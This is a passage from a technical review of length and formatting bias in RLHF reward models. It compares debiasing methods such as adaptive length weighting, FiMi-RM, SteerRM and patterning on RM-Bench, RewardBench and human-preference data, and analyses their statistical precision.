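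### Letting the weight on length depend on the prompt

Bu and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on treating length in the same way for every prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation fit for a five-year-old may want a long answer, and someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want a short one. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, learns how much length should count from the prompt itself:

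1. A shared language model reads the prompt and the response. Two linear heads turn its internal representation into a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$.
2. Each of these heads trains on the human choices with its own ranking loss. In ODIN, the ranking loss applies only to the sum of the two.
3. Extra loss terms taken from ODIN make the length head track length and the quality head ignore it.
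4. A third head, the prompt analyser, reads only the prompt and outputs a weight $k(x)$.
5. The final score is $r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + k(x)\,r^L(x,y)$. The main ranking loss applies to this score, so the human choices determine which prompts get a large $k$.

Unlike ODIN, the adaptive method keeps its length head during policy training and multiplies the length score by a prompt-dependent weight, $k(x)$. When $k(x) = 0$, only the quality head affects which of two responses to a prompt scores higher. The extra heads add 0.75% to the time it takes to score a response.

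On WebGPT the adaptive model was one point more accurate than the ordinary one. The team repeated the comparison on two other datasets and with two other base models:

| Setting | Ordinary | Length balancing | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| RM-static (dialogue) | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
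| Llama-3-8B base | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B base | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

The adaptive method scored higher than balancing and ODIN on agreement with human preferences in every comparison. It scored higher than the ordinary model in two comparisons and lower in three, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. It seems to reduce bias with less loss of agreement than the other two methods, but the evidence that it improves agreement is weak.

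The paper's description of its subsets is also misleading. Its appendix defines a pair as "length-neutral" if the annotator chose the shorter response and "length-sensitive" otherwise, so these are the opposed and aligned pairs. But the paper introduces them as questions that don't call for long answers and questions that do. A question about garlic counts as length-sensitive if the longer answer won, even if it won because the shorter one was false. The high failure rates of balancing and ODIN on "length-sensitive" data therefore don't show that these methods failed to account for a legitimate preference for length. Any model that relies less on length will tend to fail more often on pairs where the longer response won.

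A different experiment in the paper supports the adaptive idea more directly. The team took questions from four forums (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice) and measured each model's accuracy twice, once with the preferred response lengthened and the rejected one shortened, and once the other way round. The absolute difference between the two accuracies is the model's "length effect". It was high on all four forums for the ordinary model and low for ODIN. For the adaptive model it varied between forums, roughly tracking the correlation between length and human ratings on each. This experiment avoids the circularity because it groups responses by topic rather than by which one won. But four forums is very few, and an absolute difference doesn't show whether a model scores long or short responses higher.

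Bu's team then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model behind the policy | Average length (tokens) | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Length balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive weighting | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

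The policy trained on the ordinary reward model averaged 261 tokens. ODIN's policy lost to it on the aligned data (26% wins, 40% losses) but beat it on the opposed data (30% wins, 22% losses). The adaptive policy was ahead on both datasets.

Automatic judges tend to favour long answers, so the balanced policy may have lost some comparisons because its answers were short. This bias can't explain the adaptive policy's lead, because it won with shorter answers than its opponent. The policies also rank differently from the reward models, since balancing gave a more accurate reward model than ODIN but a worse policy.

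### Equal accuracy is not the same as agreement

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* presents FiMi-RM, a method that allows for the possibility that length does not affect reward linearly. FiMi-RM first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network, whose only input is a response's length, to maximize the correlation between its output and the reward model's scores. In the last stage, the two train in alternating turns of eight steps. The reward model trains on the human choices with a penalty on its correlation with the small network's output, and the small network is refitted to the remaining dependence on length. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases dipping slightly. With such a curve, a constant penalty per token would under-correct short responses and over-correct long ones.

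The team used 5,000 human-labelled dialogue pairs to test reward models built on two open language models. The last column below shows the points gained on opposed pairs divided by the points lost on aligned pairs. The break-even ratio is 1.38.

| Base model and method | Aligned | Opposed | All | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 2.2 |
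| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 1.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 2.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 2.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 1.6 |

On Gemma, where the ordinary model was below chance on opposed pairs, every correction raised the total. On Qwen, which started with a smaller bias, FiMi-RM lowered the total by 0.4 points. The length penalty, the mildest correction, gained the most for each point it lost on both models. These results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which removing a feature helps only if the model starts out giving it much more weight than people do.

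FiMi-RM brought the accuracies on the two groups closest together, and the paper treats this as the sign of success. It argues that the drop in accuracy on aligned pairs doesn't mean worse judgement, because a model can get those pairs right by counting tokens. That is a good reason to distrust a high $A$, but it doesn't show that $A$ and $B$ should be equal.

The illustrative model from the previous section shows why. People there give length a weight of 0.3, and they prefer the longer response in 57% of pairs. Splitting the agreement rates by group gives:

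| Weight on length in the reward model | Aligned | Opposed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 52.2% | 73.4% |
| 0.3 (the same as people) | 80.9% | 68.9% | 75.7% |
| 0 | 71.5% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| −0.3 | 60.0% | 84.5% | 70.6% |

The reward model that agrees best with people is 12 points more accurate on aligned pairs, where people chose the longer response, than on opposed pairs, where they chose the shorter one. A model that ignores length is more accurate on opposed pairs. People who like length choose the shorter response only when it is clearly better, so those pairs are easy to judge. The two accuracies are equal when the model's weight on length is about 0.1, a third of the weight people give it.

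If longer answers are better on average, a gap between aligned and opposed pairs remains even when people don't care about length. With a correlation of 0.3 between quality and length and the same noise in the labels, a reward model that scored only quality, and scored it perfectly, would get 80.5% of aligned pairs and 67.7% of opposed pairs right, a gap of about 13 points. The ordinary models' gaps of 24 and 33 points were therefore probably too wide, and FiMi-RM's gap of under 3 points on Gemma may well be too narrow.

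On Qwen, FiMi-RM had slightly lower preference accuracy than the ordinary reward model but picked better responses, as judged by GPT-4. The team used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses per prompt (best-of-N sampling), and had GPT-4 compare that response with the starting model's answer. Replacing the ordinary reward model with FiMi-RM raised the win rate from 73.8% to 76.4% on Qwen and from 65.8% to 67.8% on Gemma, although the chosen responses were shorter (125 tokens instead of 148 on Qwen, and 123 instead of 179 on Gemma).

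### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

Some of the best evidence that removing length can bring a score closer to people comes from ranking language models, which is a different task from judging single pairs. Suppose a judge scores model $m$ on $n$ prompts. Its average score is roughly

$$\bar q_m + w\,\bar\ell_m + \frac{\text{noise}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar q_m$ is the model's average quality, $\bar\ell_m$ its average length and $w$ the judge's excess weight on length. More prompts shrink the noise but leave the length term alone, because a wordy model is wordy on every prompt. On a single pair the noise is large and a little bias matters less. Over hundreds of prompts the bias can decide the ranking.

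*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects win rates for answer length. It fits a regression to GPT-4's verdicts on 805 instructions, using three terms: which model wrote the answer, the difference in length (squashed so that very large differences count for little more than large ones), and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. It then sets the length term to zero to calculate the corrected win rate.

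The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. Depending on whether its prompt asked for concise or detailed answers, one version of GPT-4 scored between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98 across 38 models, but a bootstrap test of the rise gives a p-value of 0.07, and simpler corrections reached 0.95 and 0.96. The gain in agreement with people is therefore plausible but not firmly established, and rank correlation does not measure whether individual verdicts improved.

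Accuracy on pairs is an unreliable guide to rankings in general. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked judge models twice, by their accuracy on human-labelled pairs and by how well they reproduced Chatbot Arena's ranking, and the two orders did not always match. Agreement with the Arena ranking also dropped sharply when the models being ranked were similar in strength, as they usually are when a developer compares versions of one model.

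Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used 4,000 Arena votes to measure how well five language-model judges agreed with single human votes and with the human ranking of nine models. Agreement with single votes was low for every judge, with Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rank correlations with the human ranking ran from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Opus 5.5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar kappas, 0.20 and 0.27, but rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.89. With nine models, that difference in correlation amounts to four pairs of models in a different order.

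For a reward model, agreement on pairs is usually more relevant than agreement on how models rank, because RLHF and best-of-N sampling use the reward model to compare one policy's responses to the same prompt, rather than to average scores over a model's whole output. A tester who uses the scores for a leaderboard should measure the ranking separately.

### How many pairs a test needs

Many of the differences above are one or two points, and most of the studies give no error bars. The right comparison is paired, with both reward models scoring the same pairs. Only the pairs on which they choose different responses carry information about which is better. Let $d$ be the share of such pairs and $\delta$ the true difference in accuracy. The number of pairs needed to detect the difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

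$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

For a loss of two points, $\delta = 0.02$:

| Pairs on which the two models choose differently | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 30% | 5,900 |

Testing the original and debiased reward models on separate sets of preference pairs is wasteful. At accuracies near 70%, each set would need about 8,400 pairs to detect a two-point loss in accuracy, and four times as many to detect a one-point loss.

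The subset accuracies give a lower bound on $d$, because accuracy in a group can't change by seven points unless the model changes its choice on at least 7% of that group's pairs. For FiMi-RM, $d$ is at least 8% on Qwen and 15% on Gemma. With 5,000 test pairs, the 95% intervals are at least ±0.8 points on Qwen and ±1.1 points on Gemma, so the 0.4-point loss on Qwen and the 0.9-point gain on Gemma are both compatible with no change. The shifts within each group, of 7 to 19 points, are far too large to be due to chance.

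WebGPT has 19,600 pairs. If Bu's team held out a tenth of them, the adaptive method's one-point gain would have a margin of error of at least 1.6 points, so it could be due to chance. The 3.2-point loss from balancing and the 4.3-point loss from ODIN would probably still exceed the margin of error.

Noise in the labels raises these numbers further. Suppose a share $e$ of votes go against what most people would choose. A model that picks the majority's choice with probability $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

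$$e + (1 - 2e)\,a$$

so every true difference shrinks by the factor $1 - 2e$, while the share of pairs on which the models differ stays the same. With $e = 0.15$, a true two-point loss appears as 1.4 points, and detecting it takes twice as many pairs. The real value of $e$ is hard to find from single votes. Han and Kim found that three judges from different companies all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the battles where each of them picked a winner, against 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Either the judges share a bias or the voters are often idiosyncratic, and one vote per battle cannot separate the two. Collecting several votes on a few hundred pairs would give a direct estimate.

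Pairs that share a prompt are not independent. OpenAssistant has several ranked responses to many prompts, and *ODIN* turns $k$ ranked responses into $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so five responses yield ten pairs from the same prompt. The confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole prompts rather than individual pairs, which usually makes it wider. For methods that retrain the reward model, results also vary with the random seed. Adding test pairs does not remove this variation, and measuring it requires training several copies with and without debiasing.

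## How RM-Bench tests resistance to style, and what debiased models score on it

Pairs from human votes usually differ in both style and substance. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from correctness. It has three versions of each response, in different styles, and pairs every correct version with every wrong one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes the benchmark among its five test sets.

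The labels in RM-Bench record which response is correct or safe, not which one people preferred. The benchmark can therefore test whether a reward model is swayed by style and whether debiasing made it worse at judging content, but not how much debiasing reduced its agreement with human preferences.

### How the benchmark is built

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts. For most of them GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong response, so a reward model can't find the correct one by recognising the style of a stronger writer. The method depends on the type of prompt:

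- For 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o answered a factual question and then inserted an error into its own answer. People checked that the first version was right and that the second really contained an error.
- For 529 mathematics and 228 programming problems, GPT-4o answered several times. The team kept one right and one wrong answer, using answer keys and unit tests to tell them apart.
- For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the correct response is a helpful answer. The wrong one is a refusal from GPT-4o, which had instructions to be overcautious.
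- For 284 harmful prompts, the correct response is GPT-4o's refusal. The wrong one comes from an uncensored Llama model, so here the two writers differ.

One chat prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement. In a similar example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. With an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, the wrong answer's score rose to 4.66.

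The first style is GPT-4o's usual one, which is detailed and uses Markdown. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. In the chat domain, the correct responses in these three styles average 423, 351 and 40 tokens respectively.

Three correct and three wrong versions give nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
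|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. The official score gives equal weight to chat, code, mathematics and safety, so one chat prompt counts about four times as much as one mathematics prompt. This makes the scores less precise than the number of prompts suggests. By a rough calculation, a Normal accuracy near 70% has a 95% interval of ±1.6 to ±2.8 points, depending on how similar a model's results are across the three comparisons for each prompt. The change in accuracy after debiasing, measured on the same pairs, is usually more precise.

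### Reading the three scores together

RM-Bench uses the same correct and wrong answers in its Easy, Normal and Hard scores and changes only their styles. A reward model that ignored style completely would therefore have the same accuracy in all nine cells, and its three scores would be equal. In human votes, the same model's accuracy could differ between aligned and opposed pairs, because they contain different responses.

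A small model with invented numbers shows how the scores move. Suppose a reward model's margin in favour of the correct response, based on content alone, varies across prompts as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance one. The response with the richer style gets a bonus $s$. Then

$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(\mu + s), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(\mu), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(\mu - s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\mu = 0.7$:

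| Style bonus ($s$) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 90.3% | 75.8% | 54.0% | 73.4% |
| +0.3 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.5% | 75.2% |
| 0 | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| −0.3 | 65.5% | 75.8% | 84.1% | 75.2% |
| −0.6 | 54.0% | 75.8% | 90.3% | 73.4% |

The average is the same for a bonus of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.6, so it can't distinguish a bias from its opposite. Removing a strong bias entirely also raises the average by only 2.4 points. The gap between Easy and Hard is much more informative, because its sign shows the direction of the bias and its size roughly indicates the strength.

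Normal accuracy is the best of the three for detecting a loss of judgement, because both responses have the same style and any bonus for style cancels out. Easy accuracy should fall when debiasing works, but a fall in Normal accuracy usually means the model has become worse at judging content.

Responses in the same style can still differ in length. In chat, the wrong detailed responses average 406 tokens against 351 for the correct ones, and the Markdown versions average 489 against 423. A length penalty can therefore raise Normal accuracy a little without improving the model's judgement. On the harmless safety prompts it can lower it, because a helpful answer is usually longer than a refusal.

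### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models when the benchmark appeared. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, 70.1%, but scored only 46.6% on Hard pairs. Of the 20 models with the highest averages, 13 scored below 50% on Hard pairs, which is worse than random guessing. By contrast, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored higher on Hard pairs (69.4%) than on Easy pairs (57.5%).

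RM-Bench scores are now far higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight small reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. People carefully verified a small part of the data. Language models labelled much more, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. Training used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with no debiasing step. The version marked 40M also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

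| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best in 2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | +42.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | +38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | +35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | +21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | +10.5 |
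| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | +4.1 |

The last model averages 96.0%. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that collects benchmark results, still listed it first on RM-Bench.

Most of this improvement came from better judgement of content, since Normal accuracy rose by 22 points between the first and last rows. The last model's gap of 4.1 points also understates its style bias, because a style bonus can change few decisions when accuracy is close to 100%. Under the simple model above, the last model's Easy and Hard scores imply a bonus of about 0.23, compared with 0.66 for the best model of 2024. A bonus of 0.23 would produce a gap of about 14 points in a model with 76% Normal accuracy. So roughly a third of the bias remains, measured relative to the variation in the model's content judgements.

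A model can also score high on RM-Bench and still have biases that the benchmark doesn't test. Fein and colleagues found that five models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, unduly favour wrong answers stated directly over correct answers that hedge.

Comparing scores across papers is risky because published results for the same model differ. InternLM2-20B-Reward has a Hard accuracy of 50.7% in the original RM-Bench paper and 62.8% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. This 12.1-point gap is as large as the effect of many debiasing methods. Running the original and debiased models with the same code is therefore safer than copying a published baseline.

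### A correction that reversed the bias

Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare three corrections that need no retraining: the length penalty, locally weighted regression on length, and their own method, which edits selected neurons. They applied each to FsfairX and to GRM, a smaller reward model built on Gemma 2 2B.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
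| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% | +38.6 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% | +22.8 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% | −20.4 |
| FsfairX, neuron edit | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% | +39.9 |
| GRM, original | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% | +41.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% | +32.8 |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% | +2.6 |
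| GRM, neuron edit | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | +38.6 |

The regression reversed FsfairX's style bias instead of removing it. FsfairX originally did much better when the correct response had the richer style, and afterwards it did much better when the correct response had the plainer one. In the simple model, the style bonus of +0.60 became a penalty of 0.30. Hard accuracy rose by 30 points and the average stayed at 71.3%, so a reader who saw only those two figures might conclude that the regression had removed the bias at no cost. Normal accuracy fell by 1.6 points, a much smaller change than those in Easy and Hard accuracy.

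The same regression worked much better on GRM. It brought the three scores within about three points of one another and lowered Normal accuracy by 1.3 points. Given these two results, a tester can't assume that a correction will have the right strength for a new model. The strength may be wrong because the regression estimates typical scores from responses to many different prompts. If a model gives low scores to the kinds of prompt that attract short answers, the regression will count part of that difference as length bias and subtract too much from long answers.

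The length penalty was milder. It narrowed FsfairX's gap by 16 points and GRM's by 8, and gave both models their best average. FsfairX's Normal accuracy rose by 1.4 points, perhaps partly because some wrong responses in RM-Bench are slightly longer than the correct ones in the same style.

The neuron edit hardly changed either model. Shinoda's team emphasise that it avoids trading Easy accuracy for Hard accuracy, but that matters little if the bias remains. On FsfairX, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy grew by 1.3 points. The edit covered only 1,900 of that model's 2.2 million neurons (0.085%), compared with 1.7% in GRM. The team suggest that this difference explains why Hard accuracy rose in GRM but not in FsfairX. They chose the number of neurons by trying 100 settings on 500 pairs from RewardBench. If the right response in such pairs often has the style that the model scores higher,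 this method will tend to select weak edits.

### Suppressing formatting features

SteerRM, a method developed by Sun and colleagues, targets Markdown in particular. The team run the reward model on 500 answers, each in a Markdown version and a plain version with the same words, and look for sparse-autoencoder features that are consistently more active when the text contains Markdown. They keep the ten strongest, most of which are in the early layers. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

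When the reward model scores a new response, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero, converts the rest back into activations, and replaces the original activations with the rebuilt ones. The rebuilt activations differ slightly from the originals even when no feature is removed, so rebuilding them can also change the score.

The team tested SteerRM on six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
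|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9% → 83.9% | 74.9% → 74.1% | 47.3% → 56.5% |
| QRM | 87.8% → 81.1% | 73.4% → 71.2% | 47.5% → 54.9% |
| URM | 83.9% → 78.3% | 73.7% → 73.0% | 53.7% → 61.0% |
| Base-RM | 85.5% → 81.3% | 73.3% → 71.8% | 51.0% → 54.4% |
| Ins-RM | 90.7% → 87.1% | 75.8% → 75.1% | 43.8% → 50.1% |
| Tulu | 91.9% → 86.4% | 73.8% → 73.6% | 33.9% → 44.2% |
| Average change (points) | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |

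Sun's team describe Normal accuracy as largely stable, which is fair given how little it changed. But it fell in all six models, so the method probably makes them slightly worse at judging responses. This is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because some of the models are closely related and all were tested on the same pairs.

Most of the style bias also remained, with the average gap between Easy and Hard falling from 42 points to about 30. This is unsurprising because SteerRM suppresses Markdown features, while RM-Bench also varies length. On the Skywork model, increasing the number of suppressed features from 5 to 50 brought the Easy, Normal and Hard scores closer together, while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%.

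In a simpler edit, Sun's team averaged the difference between a model's activations for Markdown and plain versions, then subtracted this average from the activations of every response. The Skywork model's scores went from 88.9/74.9/47.3 (Easy/Normal/Hard) to 20.8/54.0/81.5. Hard accuracy rose by 34 points, far more than with SteerRM, but Normal accuracy fell almost to chance. The edited model tended to score the plainer response higher, largely regardless of content. A rule that always chose the plainer response would get 0% on Easy pairs and 100% on Hard ones. Accuracy on the safety prompts fell from 96.5% to 50.1%.

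This result doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that sparse features are necessary. The simple edit subtracts the same vector from every response's activations, whether or not the response contains Markdown. If the reward were a linear function of the edited activations, every score would shift by the same amount and no comparison would change, so the damage must come from disturbing the model's later, nonlinear computations. The simple edit's failure is therefore not good evidence against Fein's method, which acts just before the reward head and removes however much of the direction each response contains.

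### Applying one model's correction to others

Sun's team also took the ten features they had found on the Skywork model and suppressed them in the other five.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8% → 75.9% | 73.4% → 70.0% | 47.5% → 56.1% |
| URM | 83.9% → 72.7% | 73.7% → 72.6% | 53.7% → 67.9% |
| Base-RM | 85.5% → 72.4% | 73.3% → 70.1% | 51.0% → 52.3% |
| Ins-RM | 90.7% → 75.9% | 75.8% → 75.7% | 43.8% → 52.0% |
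| Tulu | 91.9% → 54.2% | 73.8% → 63.4% | 33.9% → 62.3% |

Hard accuracy rose in every model, which the paper presents as evidence that the features transfer, but the other scores are less encouraging. URM did well, as its gap fell from 30 points to 5 and it lost only 1.1 points on Normal pairs, but its developers had built it from the Skywork model. Tulu gained the most on Hard pairs but lost 10.4 points on Normal ones, so the suppressed features were evidently doing something useful in that model besides detecting Markdown. Base-RM gained only 1.3 points on Hard pairs and lost 3.2 on Normal ones.

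The result for Ins-RM shows that comparing only two of the scores can be misleading. Its Easy and Normal accuracies ended up almost equal, as they would in a model with no style bias, but its Hard accuracy was still 24 points lower. Adding the same style bonus on every prompt can't produce this pattern, but it can arise if the model still strongly favours the richer style on some prompts and has begun to penalise it on others.

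### What the overall scores can hide

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) give separate results for each type of prompt. Their method, patterning, changes how much each training pair counts. They first train a reward model normally, then estimate how giving more weight to each of its 74,508 training pairs would change its loss on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. From these estimates they calculate weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and they retrain the model with those weights. They swap the labels of pairs with negative weights, which were 5.3% of the total.

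They trained a Gemma 2 9B model this way with five random seeds. The averages were:

| Prompts | Before: Easy / Normal / Hard | After: Easy / Normal / Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 73.2 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 74.3 / 65.9 | +60.6 → −0.4 |
| Code | 73.0 / 52.2 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 52.9 / 29.4 | +43.9 → +43.8 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 / 60.6 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 58.4 / 35.2 | +67.3 → +42.1 |
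| Safety, harmful | 99.1 / 98.6 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.4 / 99.8 | +2.2 → −7.0 |
| Safety, harmless | 96.3 / 92.2 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 75.4 / 89.1 | +21.4 → −36.9 |
| All | 87.6 / 70.6 / 42.4 | 73.6 / 69.1 / 56.6 | +45.2 → +17.0 |

Only chat comes close to equal scores, although the overall figures in the bottom row look like a moderate improvement everywhere. The bias in code did not change, and on harmless safety prompts it reversed. Normal accuracy on those harmless prompts fell by 16.8 points, while overall Normal accuracy fell by only 1.5. The harmless prompts make up about a third of the safety domain, and safety counts for a quarter of the total, so even a severe loss on them has little effect on the overall figure.

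Wang's team traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. Patterning had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, presumably because they train a model to prefer long answers. The same pairs also train it not to refuse harmless requests. When the team restored them to full weight, the drop in Normal accuracy on harmless prompts shrank from 16.8 points to 4.5, and the gain in overall Hard accuracy grew slightly.

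A second version of the method set targets for each type of prompt separately. Its overall scores were 82.0/71.2/52.6. Hard accuracy rose less, by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, but Normal accuracy on harmless prompts did not fall. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell more, by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

These weights transferred well within one model family but poorly outside it, much as SteerRM's features had transferred best to a closely related model. With the first version's weights, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in the 2B Gemma model and 13.6 points in the 27B one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

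The figures for patterning are probably optimistic, because the method uses RM-Bench both to calculate the training weights and to test the result. A fair test requires pairs that weren't used to build the correction. Reusing the benchmark also raised SteerRM's score. The Skywork model's Hard accuracy rose by 13.2 points when Sun's team chose features from RM-Bench responses, and by 9.2 points when they chose them from their own 500 answers.

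Hard accuracy also varied across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the ordinary models and 2.5 for the debiased ones. A gain of two or three points from a single training run could easily be due to chance.

### Limits of the benchmark

RM-Bench covers two style features, length and Markdown. Liu, Yao and colleagues mention others that it misses, such as one reward model's strong preference for code without any explanation. Testing another feature requires new pairs, so to test politeness, Sun's team added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and programming pairs. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, a difference of nine pairs, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

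Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses and all the rewrites. A reward model might react differently to other models' styles. The rewrites also changed more than style. Removing Markdown alone should barely change the length, but the average correct response fell from 385 tokens to 172 in the safety domain and from 720 to 500 in mathematics. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the Markdown version explains the box, the radioactive atom and the poison, all of which the plain version omits. Some of the apparent bias towards Markdown may therefore be a reasonable preference for a fuller answer.

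The evidence that RM-Bench scores predict how well a reward model trains a policy is thin. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared the scores of four reward models, each trained on different data, with the results of the policies trained with them on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07. For RewardBench it was 0.21, with a p-value of 0.51. These p-values fit a sample of 12 points, which would be four reward models on three types of task. With so few points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.85, and the three results from each reward model are not independent. The team also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, which may have affected the result.

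Models that score higher on RM-Bench do not always agree better with human preferences. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report results on both RM-Bench and PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose training data included pairs designed to counter style bias, averaged 71.3% on RM-Bench and 59.2% on PPE Preference. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored lower on RM-Bench (67.6%) but higher on PPE Preference (63.6%). The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that debiasing caused the lower agreement.

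## What standard benchmarks show about debiased models

Papers on debiasing usually report a score on a general benchmark, most often RewardBench or its successor, RewardBench 2, to check that the correction did not damage the model. Debiased models often score as well as the originals, or better. This suggests that they can still recognise correct answers, but it is weak evidence about agreement with human preferences, because few of the labels are ordinary human votes and RewardBench's preferred responses are more often the shorter ones.

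### What the benchmarks contain

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* from 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They took most of the pairs from existing test sets and checked the labels by hand. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. For most of these, a reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original.

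| Section | Prompts | What makes a response the right one |
|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | | |
| Chat | 358 | It comes from a much stronger model, or GPT-4 gave it a higher score |
| Chat Hard | 456 | It follows the instruction; most of the rejected responses are deliberate traps |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | It is the reference solution to a mathematics problem, or code without a bug |
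| **RewardBench 2** | | |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program confirms that it meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the majority answer, which the team then checked |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt, while the others answer altered versions of it |
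| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

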